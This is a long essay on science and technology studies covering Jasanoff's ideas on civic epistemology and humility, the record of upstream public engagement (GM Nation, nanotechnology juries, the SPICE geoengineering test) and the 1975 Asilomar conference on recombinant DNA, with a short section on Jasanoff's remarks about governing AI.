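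If this is right, governments cannot establish the facts first and add the values afterwards. The idea is more convincing for categories such as "unemployed" than for the half-life of caesium, which does not depend on politics. Even so, deciding how much caesium made a lamb in Cumbria unfit to sell took more than physics.

Jasanoff uses "civic epistemology" to mean the ways a particular society tests claims to knowledge before acting on them. Americans, for example, often expect rival experts to argue in public or in court, whereas Germans tend to look for agreement within a committee that represents the main interests. In the 2003 paper, she uses the phrase for something societies still have to build from knowledge that people hold privately. The concept helps explain why better data often fail to end an argument. She told the Harvard Crimson's Iqbal (2022) that disputes over facts are often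 really disputes over the credibility and integrity of the body that finds them. The Cumbrian farmers' different attitudes to the ministry and to the local ecologists fit this well.

In her Holberg lecture, Jasanoff described a brief that she and several colleagues submitted to the World Trade Organization. The United States and its allies had complained that the European Union was illegally keeping out genetically modified crops that risk assessments had found safe. Jasanoff and her colleagues argued that a full assessment would also consider what the crops displaced, because if American-style industrial agriculture replaced small organic farms, a way of life would disappear with them. She uses the term "epistemic subsidiarity" for the principle that communities should be free to make technological choices that fit their own values.

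Jasanoff says the brief had no noticeable effect at the time. Years later the EU let its member states decide whether to grow authorised crops, and she sees this as acceptance of the principle. It could equally have been a convenient way to end a deadlock between governments. The principle also works better for some technologies than for others. A country can refuse to plant a crop, but it could not have opted out of the damage that other countries' CFCs did to the ozone layer.

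### What Jasanoff has said about AI

In 2023 Jasanoff gave a lecture in Johannesburg on "self, sovereignty, and scale in the age of AI". According to the abstract in the Holberg Prize's *Constitutions 2.0*, the lecture would examine the tensions between those who originate a technology and those subject to it. The abstract also calls for constitutional thinking that crosses national borders.

She was more concrete in the Harvard Gazette's *Is AI friend or foe?* (April 2024), a discussion with the computer scientist Martin Wattenberg and the statistician Susan Murphy. She said that, after decades of studying risk, she was struck by how vague the talk of extinction was. She asked whether people imagined AI systems taking control of nuclear arsenals or displacing the human capacity to think, and said the promises people made for AI were much more specific. Her criticism was reasonable for the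 media and fiction, which she mentioned, but by then some AI developers had published threat models that named particular routes to disaster, such as help with making biological weapons. Her criticism is also somewhat at odds with the rest of her work, because the more precisely someone specifies a threat, the more the discussion tends to belong to the experts who can specify it.

Jasanoff's best illustration of framing came from Murphy's own research. Murphy works on algorithms that send suggestions to people with health conditions, and said her team's main concern was whether they were overburdening patients or causing trouble in their lives. Jasanoff admired this but asked whether, in the case of obesity, we should only nudge patients to eat better or also discuss "how Lunchables," which are packaged meals for children, "get into the lunchbox." A team could make its algorithm safe, accurate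 and considerate without ever considering the second question.

She was also doubtful about treating ethics as an addition to technical work. She recalled a discussion of nanotechnology at which someone asked whether anybody knew of a case where researchers had been told to stop on bioethical grounds, and nobody answered. She would rather ask first what a good society needs, and then whether the technology helps. The silence is weaker evidence than she suggests, because ethical review can change how researchers do a study, or discourage them from proposing it, without ending a whole line of research.

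Wattenberg's most useful disagreement with Jasanoff was about control. She had said that Americans invest in accelerators and neglect brakes. He replied that a safe driver also needs a clear view, a speedometer and an airbag, meaning better ways to observe what AI is doing and protection for people it harms. Jasanoff had already asked whose job such monitoring would be, and said that society chronically fails to pay for it.

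They also differed over who would benefit. Wattenberg mentioned a study in which ChatGPT improved the work of less skilled people more than that of the most skilled, which might reduce inequality. Jasanoff asked what would follow if that meant a machine could replace the less skilled workers, as mechanical looms had done. Whether the study's result leads to higher wages or redundancies depends on how employers respond to it, which a study of people's performance cannot measure.

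Jasanoff returned to the subject in August 2026, in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist*. Asked about AI and gene editing, she said that it is never too late to think about a technology's direction, and that technologies constrain people as well as serve them. She wants new technologies held to standards of democratic accountability that change over time. She also gave seven questions for judging how far to trust an experts-only process: who set the experts' questions, who claims to be an expert, on what authority, what evidence they use, who oversees them, how dissenters can be heard, and how disagreements get settled.

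The answers to those questions do not always favour more participation. Jasanoff said that people may be content to let physicists decide whether they have found a new particle, but may want more lay involvement on infectious disease. By that standard AI is closer to disease, since its effects reach people far outside the laboratory. Neither interview proposes a law or institution for AI, though one could use her four earlier questions to examine an AI developer's threat model.

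### Does humility help anyone decide?

Suppose a government agency has asked all four of Jasanoff's questions about sterile seed. It finds that seed companies would earn more, some farmers would get better crops, and others would lose the seed they save. Jasanoff's method does not determine whether the agency should allow the seed, whereas cost-benefit analysis would at least produce an answer.

Zeynep Pamuk, a political theorist, makes a related objection in Boston Review's *The Contours of Ignorance*, a 2021 response to an essay in which Jasanoff had applied her ideas to Covid-19. Pamuk distinguishes ignorance that nobody could have avoided from ignorance that results from choices about what to study. Humility is a suitable response to the first kind, but it may be an excuse for the second. Early Covid models that guided British and American policy concentrated on short-term health outcomes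 and left out the effects of isolation, delayed treatment for other diseases, and children's missed vaccinations. Researchers could have studied these things, and Pamuk argues that telling them to be humble about the limits of science excuses their failure to produce better knowledge.

Jay Kaufman, an epidemiologist, doubts that a lack of humility was the problem. In Boston Review's *Reaping What We Sow*, he argues that humbler or less certain officials do not explain why countries such as New Zealand did well. He blames America's failure on its hostility to any sense of mutual obligation.

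Jasanoff answered her critics in Boston Review's *Final Response*. She meant humility as a collective practice supported by institutions, not as a personal attitude. She also criticised Margaret Hamburg, a prominent public health expert who had blamed the failure on gaps in knowledge but emphasised more biology and better management. An expert told to get better knowledge may get more of the kind she already has. This is a good answer to Pamuk, and it is strengthened by Jasanoff's call in the 2003 paper for ways "to use what is already known" as well as to face the unknown. A modeller who had to say who would be hurt by closing schools would have had a reason to look at missed vaccinations. Jasanoff and Pamuk want much the same research done. The answer to Kaufman is weaker, since a country can ask who will be hurt and still decline to help them.

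Jasanoff offers no decision rule, but her defenders can point out that cost-benefit analysis gives a definite answer only after somebody has chosen which costs and benefits to count. Stirling's account of precaution offers more practical guidance than hers. He wants decision-makers to compare a technology with the alternatives, examine its claimed benefits as sceptically as its alleged risks, and stay alert for surprises. The agency considering sterile seed would then have to ask whether companies could protect their investment in another way, such as by contract. Politicians would still have to make a judgement, and Jasanoff and Stirling would both want them to make it openly and answer for it.

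Neither of them says when to stop asking. In a 2007 essay in *Nature*, quoted in BioEdge's *Scientists need humility, says Harvard prof*, Jasanoff complained that policy makers respond to uncertainty by requesting more research, although perfect knowledge never arrives. But an agency could also spend years on her four questions, and sometimes a minister has to act the same day. For example, a consultation on the purposes of food regulation would not have helped Michael Jopling on the day he announced the ban on Cumbrian sheep.

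## Upstream public engagement and its record before AI

In the early 2000s, STS scholars argued that the public should deliberate on a new technology's purposes before anyone has settled its design and funding. They called this upstream engagement. Starting this early is one way to avoid consulting people in the middle of a crisis.

The idea spread in Britain through *See-through Science* (Wilsdon and Willis, 2004), a pamphlet from the London think tank Demos. The pamphlet described how British scientists had tried to deal with public mistrust. After the Royal Society's 1985 report, they mostly tried to educate people, in line with the deficit model. BSE and the conflict over genetically modified (GM) crops suggested that this had failed, and in 2000 a House of Lords committee detected "a new mood for dialogue". More focus groups and citizens' juries followed. In a citizens' jury, 12 to 20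 ordinary people question experts for several days and then make recommendations.

Wilsdon and Willis thought that most of these exercises came too late and focused too much on risk. They drew on research at Lancaster University that compared attitudes to GM crops and information technology. Policy makers tended to ask what the risks were, while members of the public also asked what might take everyone by surprise, who would deal with it, and whether they could trust those people.

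The pamphlet also uses Stirling's distinction between three motives for consulting people. A council planning a bypass might consult residents because they have a right to be heard (a normative motive), because it hopes to avoid protests (an instrumental one), or because residents know where children cross the road (a substantive one). Wilsdon and Willis wanted engagement to be substantive, so that it changed what scientists and companies made.

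### The Collingridge dilemma

Discussing a technology early is difficult because nobody yet knows what it will do. David Collingridge, a British STS scholar, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and Genus and Stirling quote his version in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. In a technology's early years, a government could control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are obvious, control has become slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908, changing how people built and used cars would have been easy, but nobody could have predicted their effect on city air. By the time the pollution was obvious, whole cities depended on cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes how groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it and obstruct its control.

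Supporters of upstream engagement hope that a wide range of people will think of consequences that experts miss. They also believe that people can judge a technology's purpose before they know its effects. The second idea is better founded. A farmer in 1998 could object to the purpose of sterile seed without forecasting its environmental effects. A citizens' jury in 1908 would probably have foreseen smog no better than the engineers did.

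Collingridge himself put little faith in foresight. He advised governments to keep several options open and to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. A country that plans forty small power stations can stop after three if they work badly, but one that builds two large stations has spent most of the money before it learns anything. He also described a "hedging circle", in which energy planners who fear shortages forecast high growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more electricity because more is available, so the forecast seems to have been right.

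Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but neglect this advice. They also criticise Collingridge for not saying how to decide who is affected by a technology or how those people could gain influence over it.

### GM Nation

In 2003 the British government was considering whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially. On the advice of its biotechnology commission, it sponsored a national debate called GM Nation?, overseen by an independent board. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005), written by the official evaluators, explains how the debate worked.

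The organisers began with nine workshops of 16 to 20 people, eight of them for members of the public not already involved in the issue. They wanted these people's concerns, not just the experts', to shape the debate. The main events ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003. About 1,000 people came to six large public meetings, while councils, voluntary groups and others held several hundred smaller ones. The board put total attendance at roughly 20,000. It also received 36,553 completed questionnaires, about half on paper and half online.

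Anyone could take part, so the participants might not resemble the wider public. For comparison, the board recruited 77 people from a broad cross-section of the population into ten small groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and between meetings its members researched GM crops on their own and kept diaries.

More than half of the people who returned questionnaires said they never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain. A separate opinion survey by the evaluators found about as many people undecided as opposed, so the questionnaires probably exaggerated public opposition. The 77 people in the small groups were less hostile than the questionnaire respondents at the start, but many of their concerns hardened as they learned more. This counts against the deficit model, which attributes public opposition to a lack of knowledge.

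Ministers never made clear what they would do with the result. According to Hansard, Michael Meacher, the environment minister, said in March 2003 that the government would judge the debate by the opportunities it gave people to understand the issues and reach their own view. The board's own indicators of success included a more demanding test, whether its report influenced the government.

GM Nation did poorly by that test. In March 2004 the government rejected a general ban. It approved one GM maize in principle, with conditions, and opposed GM beet and oilseed rape because official field trials had found that growing them harmed farmland wildlife. These decisions followed the trials much more closely than the debate. Within weeks Bayer, the company behind the maize, dropped it, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. Opponents of GM crops got much of what they wanted, but little of that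 was due to the debate.

The debate also closed before the field trials had reported their results. In Green Lib Dems' *GM PUBLIC DEBATE WAS A FIG LEAF* (2003), the Liberal Democrat MP Andrew George called for it to be rerun. A committee of MPs called the exercise "an opportunity missed" and criticised its funding, according to *Government face GM debate criticism* (2003), a news report copied by the campaign group GMWatch. Wilsdon and Willis thought the worst flaw was that seed companies and other institutions had already made their main commitments. *Moving engagement upstream* (Rogers-Hayden, 2007) points out that engagement this late may be no more than a token, whatever its organisers intend. If so, GM Nation is good evidence against late consultation, but it did not test early engagement.

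### Two attempts with nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of millionths of a millimetre, looked like a better test of upstream engagement. Wilsdon and Willis thought much of it was about as far along in 2004 as biotechnology had been around 1980, so its uses were still open. They proposed a public debate called "Nano Nation?", in which the government would explain beforehand how it would use the results, and the public's questions would help set research priorities.

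Nobody held a debate on that scale, but in 2005 Greenpeace, the *Guardian* and university researchers in Cambridge and Newcastle organised a citizens' jury called NanoJury UK. Some twenty people from Halifax, in West Yorkshire, questioned scientists and other witnesses over several weeks. They asked for plain-English labels on products containing manufactured nanoparticles and for public research money to go towards areas such as health and the environment. The sponsors controlled neither labelling law nor the national research budget, and the jury's effect on either is hard to detect.

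A later exercise had more influence because a funding body ran it. In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council held workshops with 44 members of the public in four cities before inviting bids for research on nanotechnology in medicine. It asked them about several possible lines of research. They liked devices that would help people prevent illness or detect it early. They were warier of devices that would diagnose and treat people automatically, because these would take control away from the patient. The council used these preferences in writing its call for bids.

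This is one of the clearest cases of upstream engagement affecting a decision. It worked partly because the council asked a narrow question that it had the power to answer. The participants could help choose between medical uses of nanotechnology, but the council had already decided to spend the money on nanotechnology rather than on, for example, more nurses.

### SPICE and the test that never took place

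SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) was a British research project on cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It began in 2010 with money from the research councils. Most of the work took place in laboratories and on computers, but the engineers also planned an outdoor test at a disused airfield in Norfolk. They would have raised a balloon to one kilometre and pumped water up a hose attached to it, with no effect on the climate.

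A conventional risk assessment would have given little reason to object to the test, since the most likely accident was a falling hose. But the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council set up an independent panel to review the test in stages against wider criteria. In June 2011 the panel was satisfied with the team's plans for safety and regulatory compliance, but wanted more work on how the team would explain the project, examine the technology's possible uses and effects, and find out what the public and interested groups thought.

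The council postponed the test that September. Campaigners were calling for its cancellation, including the ETC Group, which had coined "Terminator gene" under an earlier name. In May 2012 the team cancelled the test. Matthew Watson, the project's leader, said the main reasons were the lack of agreed rules for geoengineering research and a possible conflict of interest, because people involved in the project had earlier applied for a patent on similar technology. The indoor research continued.

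Researchers at Cardiff University held workshops on the test with about thirty people in three cities. Almost all of them were willing to let it go ahead, though very few were comfortable with the idea of using the particles. Campaign groups, an expert panel and the scientists' own doubts had more influence on the decision to stop the test than these participants did. Supporters of the test could fairly object that Britain lost some harmless engineering data. But the patent was a real problem, and reviewers who considered only the physical dangers of the balloon would have had no reason to look for it.

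### Responsible innovation

Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten used SPICE as their main case in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). Owen and Macnaghten had helped run the review, so they were partly assessing their own work. Their framework has four parts, each of which can be applied to the balloon.

Anticipation means exploring what might happen without claiming to predict it, for instance by asking how a full-scale system could change rainfall in other countries. Reflexivity means that researchers and funders examine their own assumptions, such as that a test with water is only an engineering matter. Inclusion means involving people from outside the project, for example through workshops like Cardiff's. Responsiveness is the capacity to change course based on what is learned from the other three. The council showed some responsiveness when it postponed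 the test.

Responsiveness is the most important of these, because a laboratory can anticipate, reflect and consult without changing anything. It is also the hardest to secure. The council could postpone SPICE because it was funding the project, but there may be no outside body able to postpone a project that a private company funds itself. Wilsdon and Willis had already noticed that companies did most of Britain's research and that few of them had any interest in public engagement.

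The research council adopted a version of the framework, and the European Union made "responsible research and innovation" a theme of Horizon 2020, its large research programme. Genus and Stirling think the idea lost some of its force as it became policy. They argue that EU policies tended to treat innovation as good in itself, and to start from technologies that powerful interests already favoured and then look for problems these might solve. For example, a government worried about cold homes might ask how "smart" heating controls could help without ever comparing them with loft insulation. Genus and Stirling also find that writers on responsible innovation say too little about accountability, meaning who can demand an explanation from innovators, and focus more on scientists, companies and funders than on citizens.

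### Who takes part, and who has to listen

Critics of public engagement often point out that it attracts people who already care about the issue. This was a serious weakness of GM Nation's questionnaires. Organisers can reduce the problem by recruiting participants themselves, as they did for GM Nation's small groups and the nanotechnology workshops. But samples of 77 and 44 people are too small to estimate national opinion reliably. Small groups are more useful for finding out which questions people raise once they have had time to think, and a proper survey can then measure how many others share their concerns.

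A more damaging criticism is that governments hold these exercises to win acceptance for decisions they have already made. Wilsdon and Willis found evidence of this in the government's ten-year science strategy, which promised upstream debate partly because public scepticism might otherwise hold technologies back. Wynne called almost all of the new commitment to public engagement "something of a mirage", since experts still decided which issues people could discuss. It was also doubtful that there was a general crisis of trust. Soft Machines' *Uncertainties about public engagement*, a blog post on a later Demos report, mentions a poll in which 86% of people thought science made a good contribution to society, up five points.

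But the government's motives did not determine the outcome. If ministers hoped that GM Nation would make the public more comfortable with GM crops, they were disappointed. Stirling judges an exercise by whether it opens up a decision by exposing different assumptions and options, or closes it down by giving officials a single answer to cite. A government with selfish motives can still run an exercise that opens up a decision if it lets participants choose some of the questions and publishes what they say.

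Officials usually have no duty to act on the results of public engagement, and the same difficulty comes up in public deliberation on AI. This is reasonable, because twenty people from Halifax have no mandate to govern, and voters cannot remove them if their advice turns out badly. Wilsdon and Willis accept that elected politicians must make the final decision. They ask that a government explain at the start how it will use the results, and show afterwards how new regulations have taken account of them. GM Nation did not meet the first of these modest demands.

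### Nordmann's objection to imagining the future

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects to a different part of the programme, the attempt to imagine what a new technology will do to society. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he accepts preparing for events such as a plane crashing into a nuclear power station. Firefighters train for this, and can do so sensibly because planes, crashes and power stations are all part of the world they know. He thinks preparing for the loss of privacy when machines can read minds is quite different, because that loss would depend on scientific breakthroughs that may never happen, and on a society that would have changed in unknowable ways by the time they did.

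Nordmann also argues that people in that future society will have their own values, shaped partly by the technology, so judging it on their behalf is paternalistic. Treating a speculative technology as if it were on its way also makes it seem inevitable, which suits its promoters. Assessors who focus on such technologies may miss what is already happening. His example is fracking, an old technique for extracting gas and oil that surprised policy makers who had been watching for the latest scientific developments. He even considers it hubris to try to solve the Collingridge dilemma, because this assumes that somebody could control the course of history by intervening at the right moment.

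David Guston, an American scholar of science policy, replied that an "ethical ostrich" who ignores the future to concentrate on the present may help to perpetuate present injustices. What counts as speculative also changes. In 2023 researchers in Texas used brain scans to reconstruct the gist of stories that people were listening to. The method worked only with cooperative volunteers, after many hours of training on each one, so it was far from mind reading. Even so, thinking about mental privacy ten years earlier would have been worthwhile.

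The argument about paternalism is too broad. A government that builds a motorway or drains a marsh, or decides not to, also shapes the lives of people whose values it cannot know. Nordmann's warning about inevitability is more useful. He recommends treating a promoter's vision as a proposal and asking whether we want it, regardless of whether it is likely. This would leave most of upstream engagement intact, since people can ask who is paying for a research programme, and why, without a forecast. But it would rule out asking a citizens' jury to choose regulations for a device that nobody knows how to build.

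SPICE meets Nordmann's standards fairly well. He observes that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere is the easiest climate engineering proposal to extrapolate from experience, because volcanoes already do something similar.

### STS turns on its own methods

By the 2010s some STS scholars had begun to criticise public participation as they had long criticised science. Chilvers and Kearnes (2019), in *Remaking Participation in Science and Democracy*, accuse their colleagues of "residual realism". STS scholars had argued for decades that scientific knowledge depends on how people produce it, but when they organised or evaluated a consultation, they often assumed that "the public" already existed, with opinions that the right method could collect.

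Chilvers and Kearnes think that an engagement exercise helps to create the public it consults. GM Nation's small groups are an example. The organisers wanted to hear from ordinary people but had them spend two weeks reading about GM crops and keeping diaries, so what the groups said at the second meeting was partly a product of the exercise. Their views still have value, just as a jury's verdict does even though it is a product of the trial, but nobody should present them as what the British public had thought all along.

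Chilvers and Kearnes also object to treating participation as separate events, each attached to an official decision. People take part in arguments about technology when they protest, boycott a product or use it in ways its makers did not intend. Chilvers and Kearnes want researchers to study how these activities affect one another, and organisers to examine whom their own methods exclude and what harm those methods might do. The GM controversy supports their view, since shoppers and protesters had put pressure on supermarkets and seed companies for years before the government organised a meeting.

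They list inclusion, representativeness and influence on decisions among the standards of the older view, and put more weight on qualities such as reflexivity, humility and diversity. The drawback is that these are harder to check, and an official who had ignored a consultation might prefer to have it judged on those qualities. People who had debated GM crops in a town hall would probably still want to know whether the debate had influenced the government.

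## How the 1975 Asilomar conference narrowed the risks of recombinant DNA

GM crops depend on recombinant DNA, a technique biologists developed in the early 1970s for joining DNA from different organisms. They cut two pieces of DNA with an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends, so that a toad gene, for example, will attach to bacterial DNA. They usually insert the gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy when they divide, and put the plasmid into *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. The bacterium's descendants then carry the toad gene and may make the protein it codes for. Companies now make human insulin in much the same way.

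In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to agree on how to conduct recombinant DNA experiments safely. Many scientists remember the meeting as a triumph of responsible self-government, while STS scholars often cite it as a case of experts deciding which risks count. Both are describing what is now called the Asilomar model, in which the researchers who develop a technology define its risks and propose the rules.

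### From one experiment to a moratorium

The controversy began with a cancer experiment planned at Stanford University, where the biochemist Paul Berg was working with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, and in June 1971 she described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so bacteria carrying tumour genes might spread among people. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), Berg consulted colleagues and postponed that part of the work.

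Some biologists were already asking wider questions. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes a class Mertz took at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which the biologist Ethan Signer discussed how people might use gene manipulation for therapy, eugenics and war. Signer wanted a public discussion of who would decide how to use it and on whom.

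In January 1973 Berg organised a smaller meeting at Asilomar on the hazards of tumour viruses. Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths "might be a small price" for the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the experiments, who would get none of the fame. They disagreed about who may impose a risk on whom, a question that virology could not settle.

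That June, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer revealed that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids and put the result into *E. coli*. "Now we can combine any DNA," someone in the audience said. Two worried researchers asked the conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to hold a discussion of the hazards. The participants discussed them for about half an hour on the last morning and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to form a committee. In the resulting letter, which *Science* published in September, Singer and Söll warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public.

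The Academy put Berg in charge, and he picked six colleagues. The group met at MIT for one day in April 1974 and in July published what became known as the Berg letter. They asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or make harmless strains produce toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses. The group also urged caution in putting any animal DNA into bacteria, and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines.

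The letter ended by calling for an international meeting of "involved scientists". By then, the question Signer had put to society had narrowed to which experiments might create a dangerous microbe, and scientists would answer it.

### What the meeting set aside

Berg drew up the final invitation list. About 90 of the participants were American and about 60 came from 12 other countries. The lawyer Harold Green recalls in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking* that he was one of five nonscientists invited. Sixteen journalists also came, having promised to publish nothing until the conference ended.

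*CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 essay by Jasanoff, the STS scholar Benjamin Hurlbut and the bioengineer Krishanu Saha in *Issues in Science and Technology*, is the best-known critique of what the participants discussed. They write that American voices dominated, with only a "sprinkling" of Europeans. This is a little unfair, since most of the 60 foreigners came from Europe. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, also credit the European Molecular Biology Organization with a key part in guidelines on both continents. But the three critics are right that nobody came from the developing world, where many farmers would later argue about GM seed.

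They also say that the organisers explicitly kept biosecurity (including weapons) and ethics off the agenda. Leaving out weapons was partly justified because governments had already negotiated a treaty banning biological weapons, which took effect a month after the meeting. But Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that the treaty has no provisions for verification. The Soviet Union joined the treaty, sent five scientists to Asilomar, and secretly ran a large weapons programme that came to use genetic engineering. A few days of discussion in California would be very unlikely to have stopped the programme, but because weapons were left out, the rules for the new technique were based on the assumption that its users meant well.

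By excluding ethics, the conference left out the question of altering human beings. The public had been arguing about this since the 1960s, and *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* reports that many people saw recombinant DNA as the first real step towards it. The *New York Times* mentioned "armies of obedient slaves" in 1975. Most of the biologists had no plans to alter people, and Mertz later said that putting DNA into *E. coli* was a long way from changing people's genes. This was true, but people who want a say in the direction of research have to speak up while the goal is still distant.

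The neglect of commercial uses is harder to excuse, because they were close. Stanford had filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Yi reports that Berg knew about the effort. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The participants included employees of Merck, General Electric and the drug company G.D. Searle. Yet they did not discuss who would own the technique, who would profit from it, or how the dangers might change when a company grew bacteria in vats instead of flasks.

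The last large omission was the deliberate release of modified organisms into places such as fields and rivers. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha say the scientists left it out because they felt unable to assess or manage the risks reliably. That was honest, but the difficulty of assessing a risk is a poor reason to leave it out of a meeting about risks. Release was already a realistic prospect. Ananda Chakrabarty, who attended from General Electric, had applied for a patent on a bacterium meant to eat spilled oil, which he had made by an older method. The French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who also attended, later regretted the absence of "ecologists with a global point of view".

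### How the rest became a question of containment

The remaining danger was that an organism might accidentally escape from a laboratory. The organisers had divided even this danger among three working groups, one on plasmids and bacterial viruses, one on animal viruses, and one on DNA from animals and other higher organisms.

David Baltimore, an MIT virologist, opened the meeting on 24 February by saying that the hazards mattered more for its purposes than the benefits. He also warned that if the participants could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. He overlooked Congress, which could also have acted, but his warning gave the biologists a good reason to settle on something by Thursday.

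On Tuesday the plasmid group proposed a detailed system for classifying experiments by hazard. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infections, asked which of its members had handled organisms that could cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little experience. So the meeting lacked some of the relevant experts even on the one question left on its agenda.

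The same afternoon Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, led a session on biological containment, which became the meeting's most important idea. Until then people had mostly discussed physical containment, which uses equipment such as sealed cabinets and filtered air to keep organisms in. Brenner urged researchers to also use microbes too weak to survive outside the lab, so that any bacteria a technician carried home on his sleeve would die. Some specialists in bacterial viruses stayed up that night and had drafted a design for a safer virus by morning.

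On Wednesday the participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that had grown out of the movement against the Vietnam War. The group did not believe that molecular biologists could regulate the technology wisely on their own, and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a part in the decisions. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

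That evening a panel of lawyers told the biologists that the public would insist on having a say. One panelist, Roger Dworkin, explained how a laboratory might have to pay for injuries and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the rules. (The title of his later comments, *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (Dworkin, 1978), describes the event well.) Fredrickson thinks the lawyers' warnings made the scientists more determined to unite and finish the work themselves.

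The organisers stayed up writing a statement. On Thursday morning Brenner proposed testing opinion on one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority agreed. Participants spent the rest of the morning discussing which safeguards should apply to which experiments. When Berg called for a final vote just before lunch, Cohen protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording. Only four or five people voted against it, including Watson, who now wanted far fewer restrictions.

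Once the participants had accepted Brenner's sentence, they could answer almost any objection about danger by moving an experiment to a higher level of containment. But filters and weaker bacteria could not address objections about purpose, such as the view that nobody should patent a living thing or that the money would do more good elsewhere.

### The NIH guidelines and their relaxation

The day after the conference, an NIH advisory committee made up mostly of biomedical researchers met and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The NIH published full guidelines on 23 June 1976. Fredrickson, the NIH director who issued them, also wrote the fullest history of Asilomar used here.

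The guidelines had four levels of physical containment. P1 was ordinary careful laboratory practice. P2 also restricted entry and required cabinets for work that might throw droplets into the air. A P3 laboratory was kept at lower air pressure than the corridor, so air flowed in when someone opened the door. P4 meant a sealed building with airlocks, where workers showered before leaving.

Biological containment for *E. coli* also had three levels. EK-1 was the standard laboratory strain, K-12, which already survives poorly in the gut. For EK-2, researchers had to weaken the strain until no more than one bacterium in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA outside special laboratory conditions. EK-3 was an EK-2 strain that had also passed tests in animals or people.

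A researcher could trade one kind of containment against the other. To clone random pieces of monkey DNA, for instance, she could use an EK-2 strain in a P4 laboratory or an EK-3 strain in a P3 laboratory. The guidelines prohibited a few experiments altogether, including deliberate release, a subject the conference had set aside and the NIH now postponed. In 1983 the NIH approved a field test of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost. Campaigners sued, and a federal judge stopped the test because the agency had not properly considered the environmental effects.

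The guidelines covered only federally funded work, so companies followed them voluntarily. Researchers had not always kept voluntary promises. Before Asilomar, the NIH virologist Andrew Lewis had persuaded the agency to share certain hybrid viruses only with researchers who signed an agreement on precautions, and Fredrickson notes that a number of them broke it. Even federally funded scientists did not always obey the guidelines, and Yi mentions a breach at the University of California, San Francisco, during the race to clone the insulin gene.

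In 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut pathogen. That December an overflow crowd attended an NIH meeting on relaxing the rules, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Recombinant DNA* (1977). Fredrickson dates the first substantial relaxation to the end of 1978. The NIH later loosened the guidelines further in some areas and tightened them in others, and they are still in force.

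At Falmouth, bringing in people who understood gut infections lowered the estimate of danger, whereas STS scholars usually argue that a wider range of experts will notice more dangers. Anderson and a colleague had already presented evidence at Asilomar that the E. coli strain K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for people to absorb such calculations.

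### The Cambridge review board

Non-scientists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, got a chance to judge the same risks. In February 1976 Harvard placed a small notice in the local paper about a meeting on plans to "renovate" some laboratory space. The notice did not mention recombinant DNA, although the space was to become a P3 laboratory for it, and few people came. But some Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory, and scientists worried about safety invited city councillor Barbara Ackermann to watch an internal review. In June the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story, "Biohazards at Harvard", and a secretary showed it to Mayor Alfred Vellucci.

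Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, takes Vellucci's concern seriously, even though Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. Many of his supporters lived near factories, and he suspected that his own father had died of a disease caught at work in the city. At a public hearing he asked whether it would be safer to do the experiments in a P4 laboratory far from any town than in a P3 laboratory in one of America's most crowded cities. The question was fair, because the NIH system specified the type of laboratory and bacterium for each experiment but not where the laboratory should be.

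After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. (Scheffler says the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA work.) The council also asked for a review board. The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter of 6 August. He had rejected a panel of supporters and opponents because each side would try to win over the neutral members (City of Cambridge, 1976). He had also rejected a panel of scientists because scientists were the ones disagreeing, and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones without fixed views. He also worried about letting scientists control experiments in which they had an interest.

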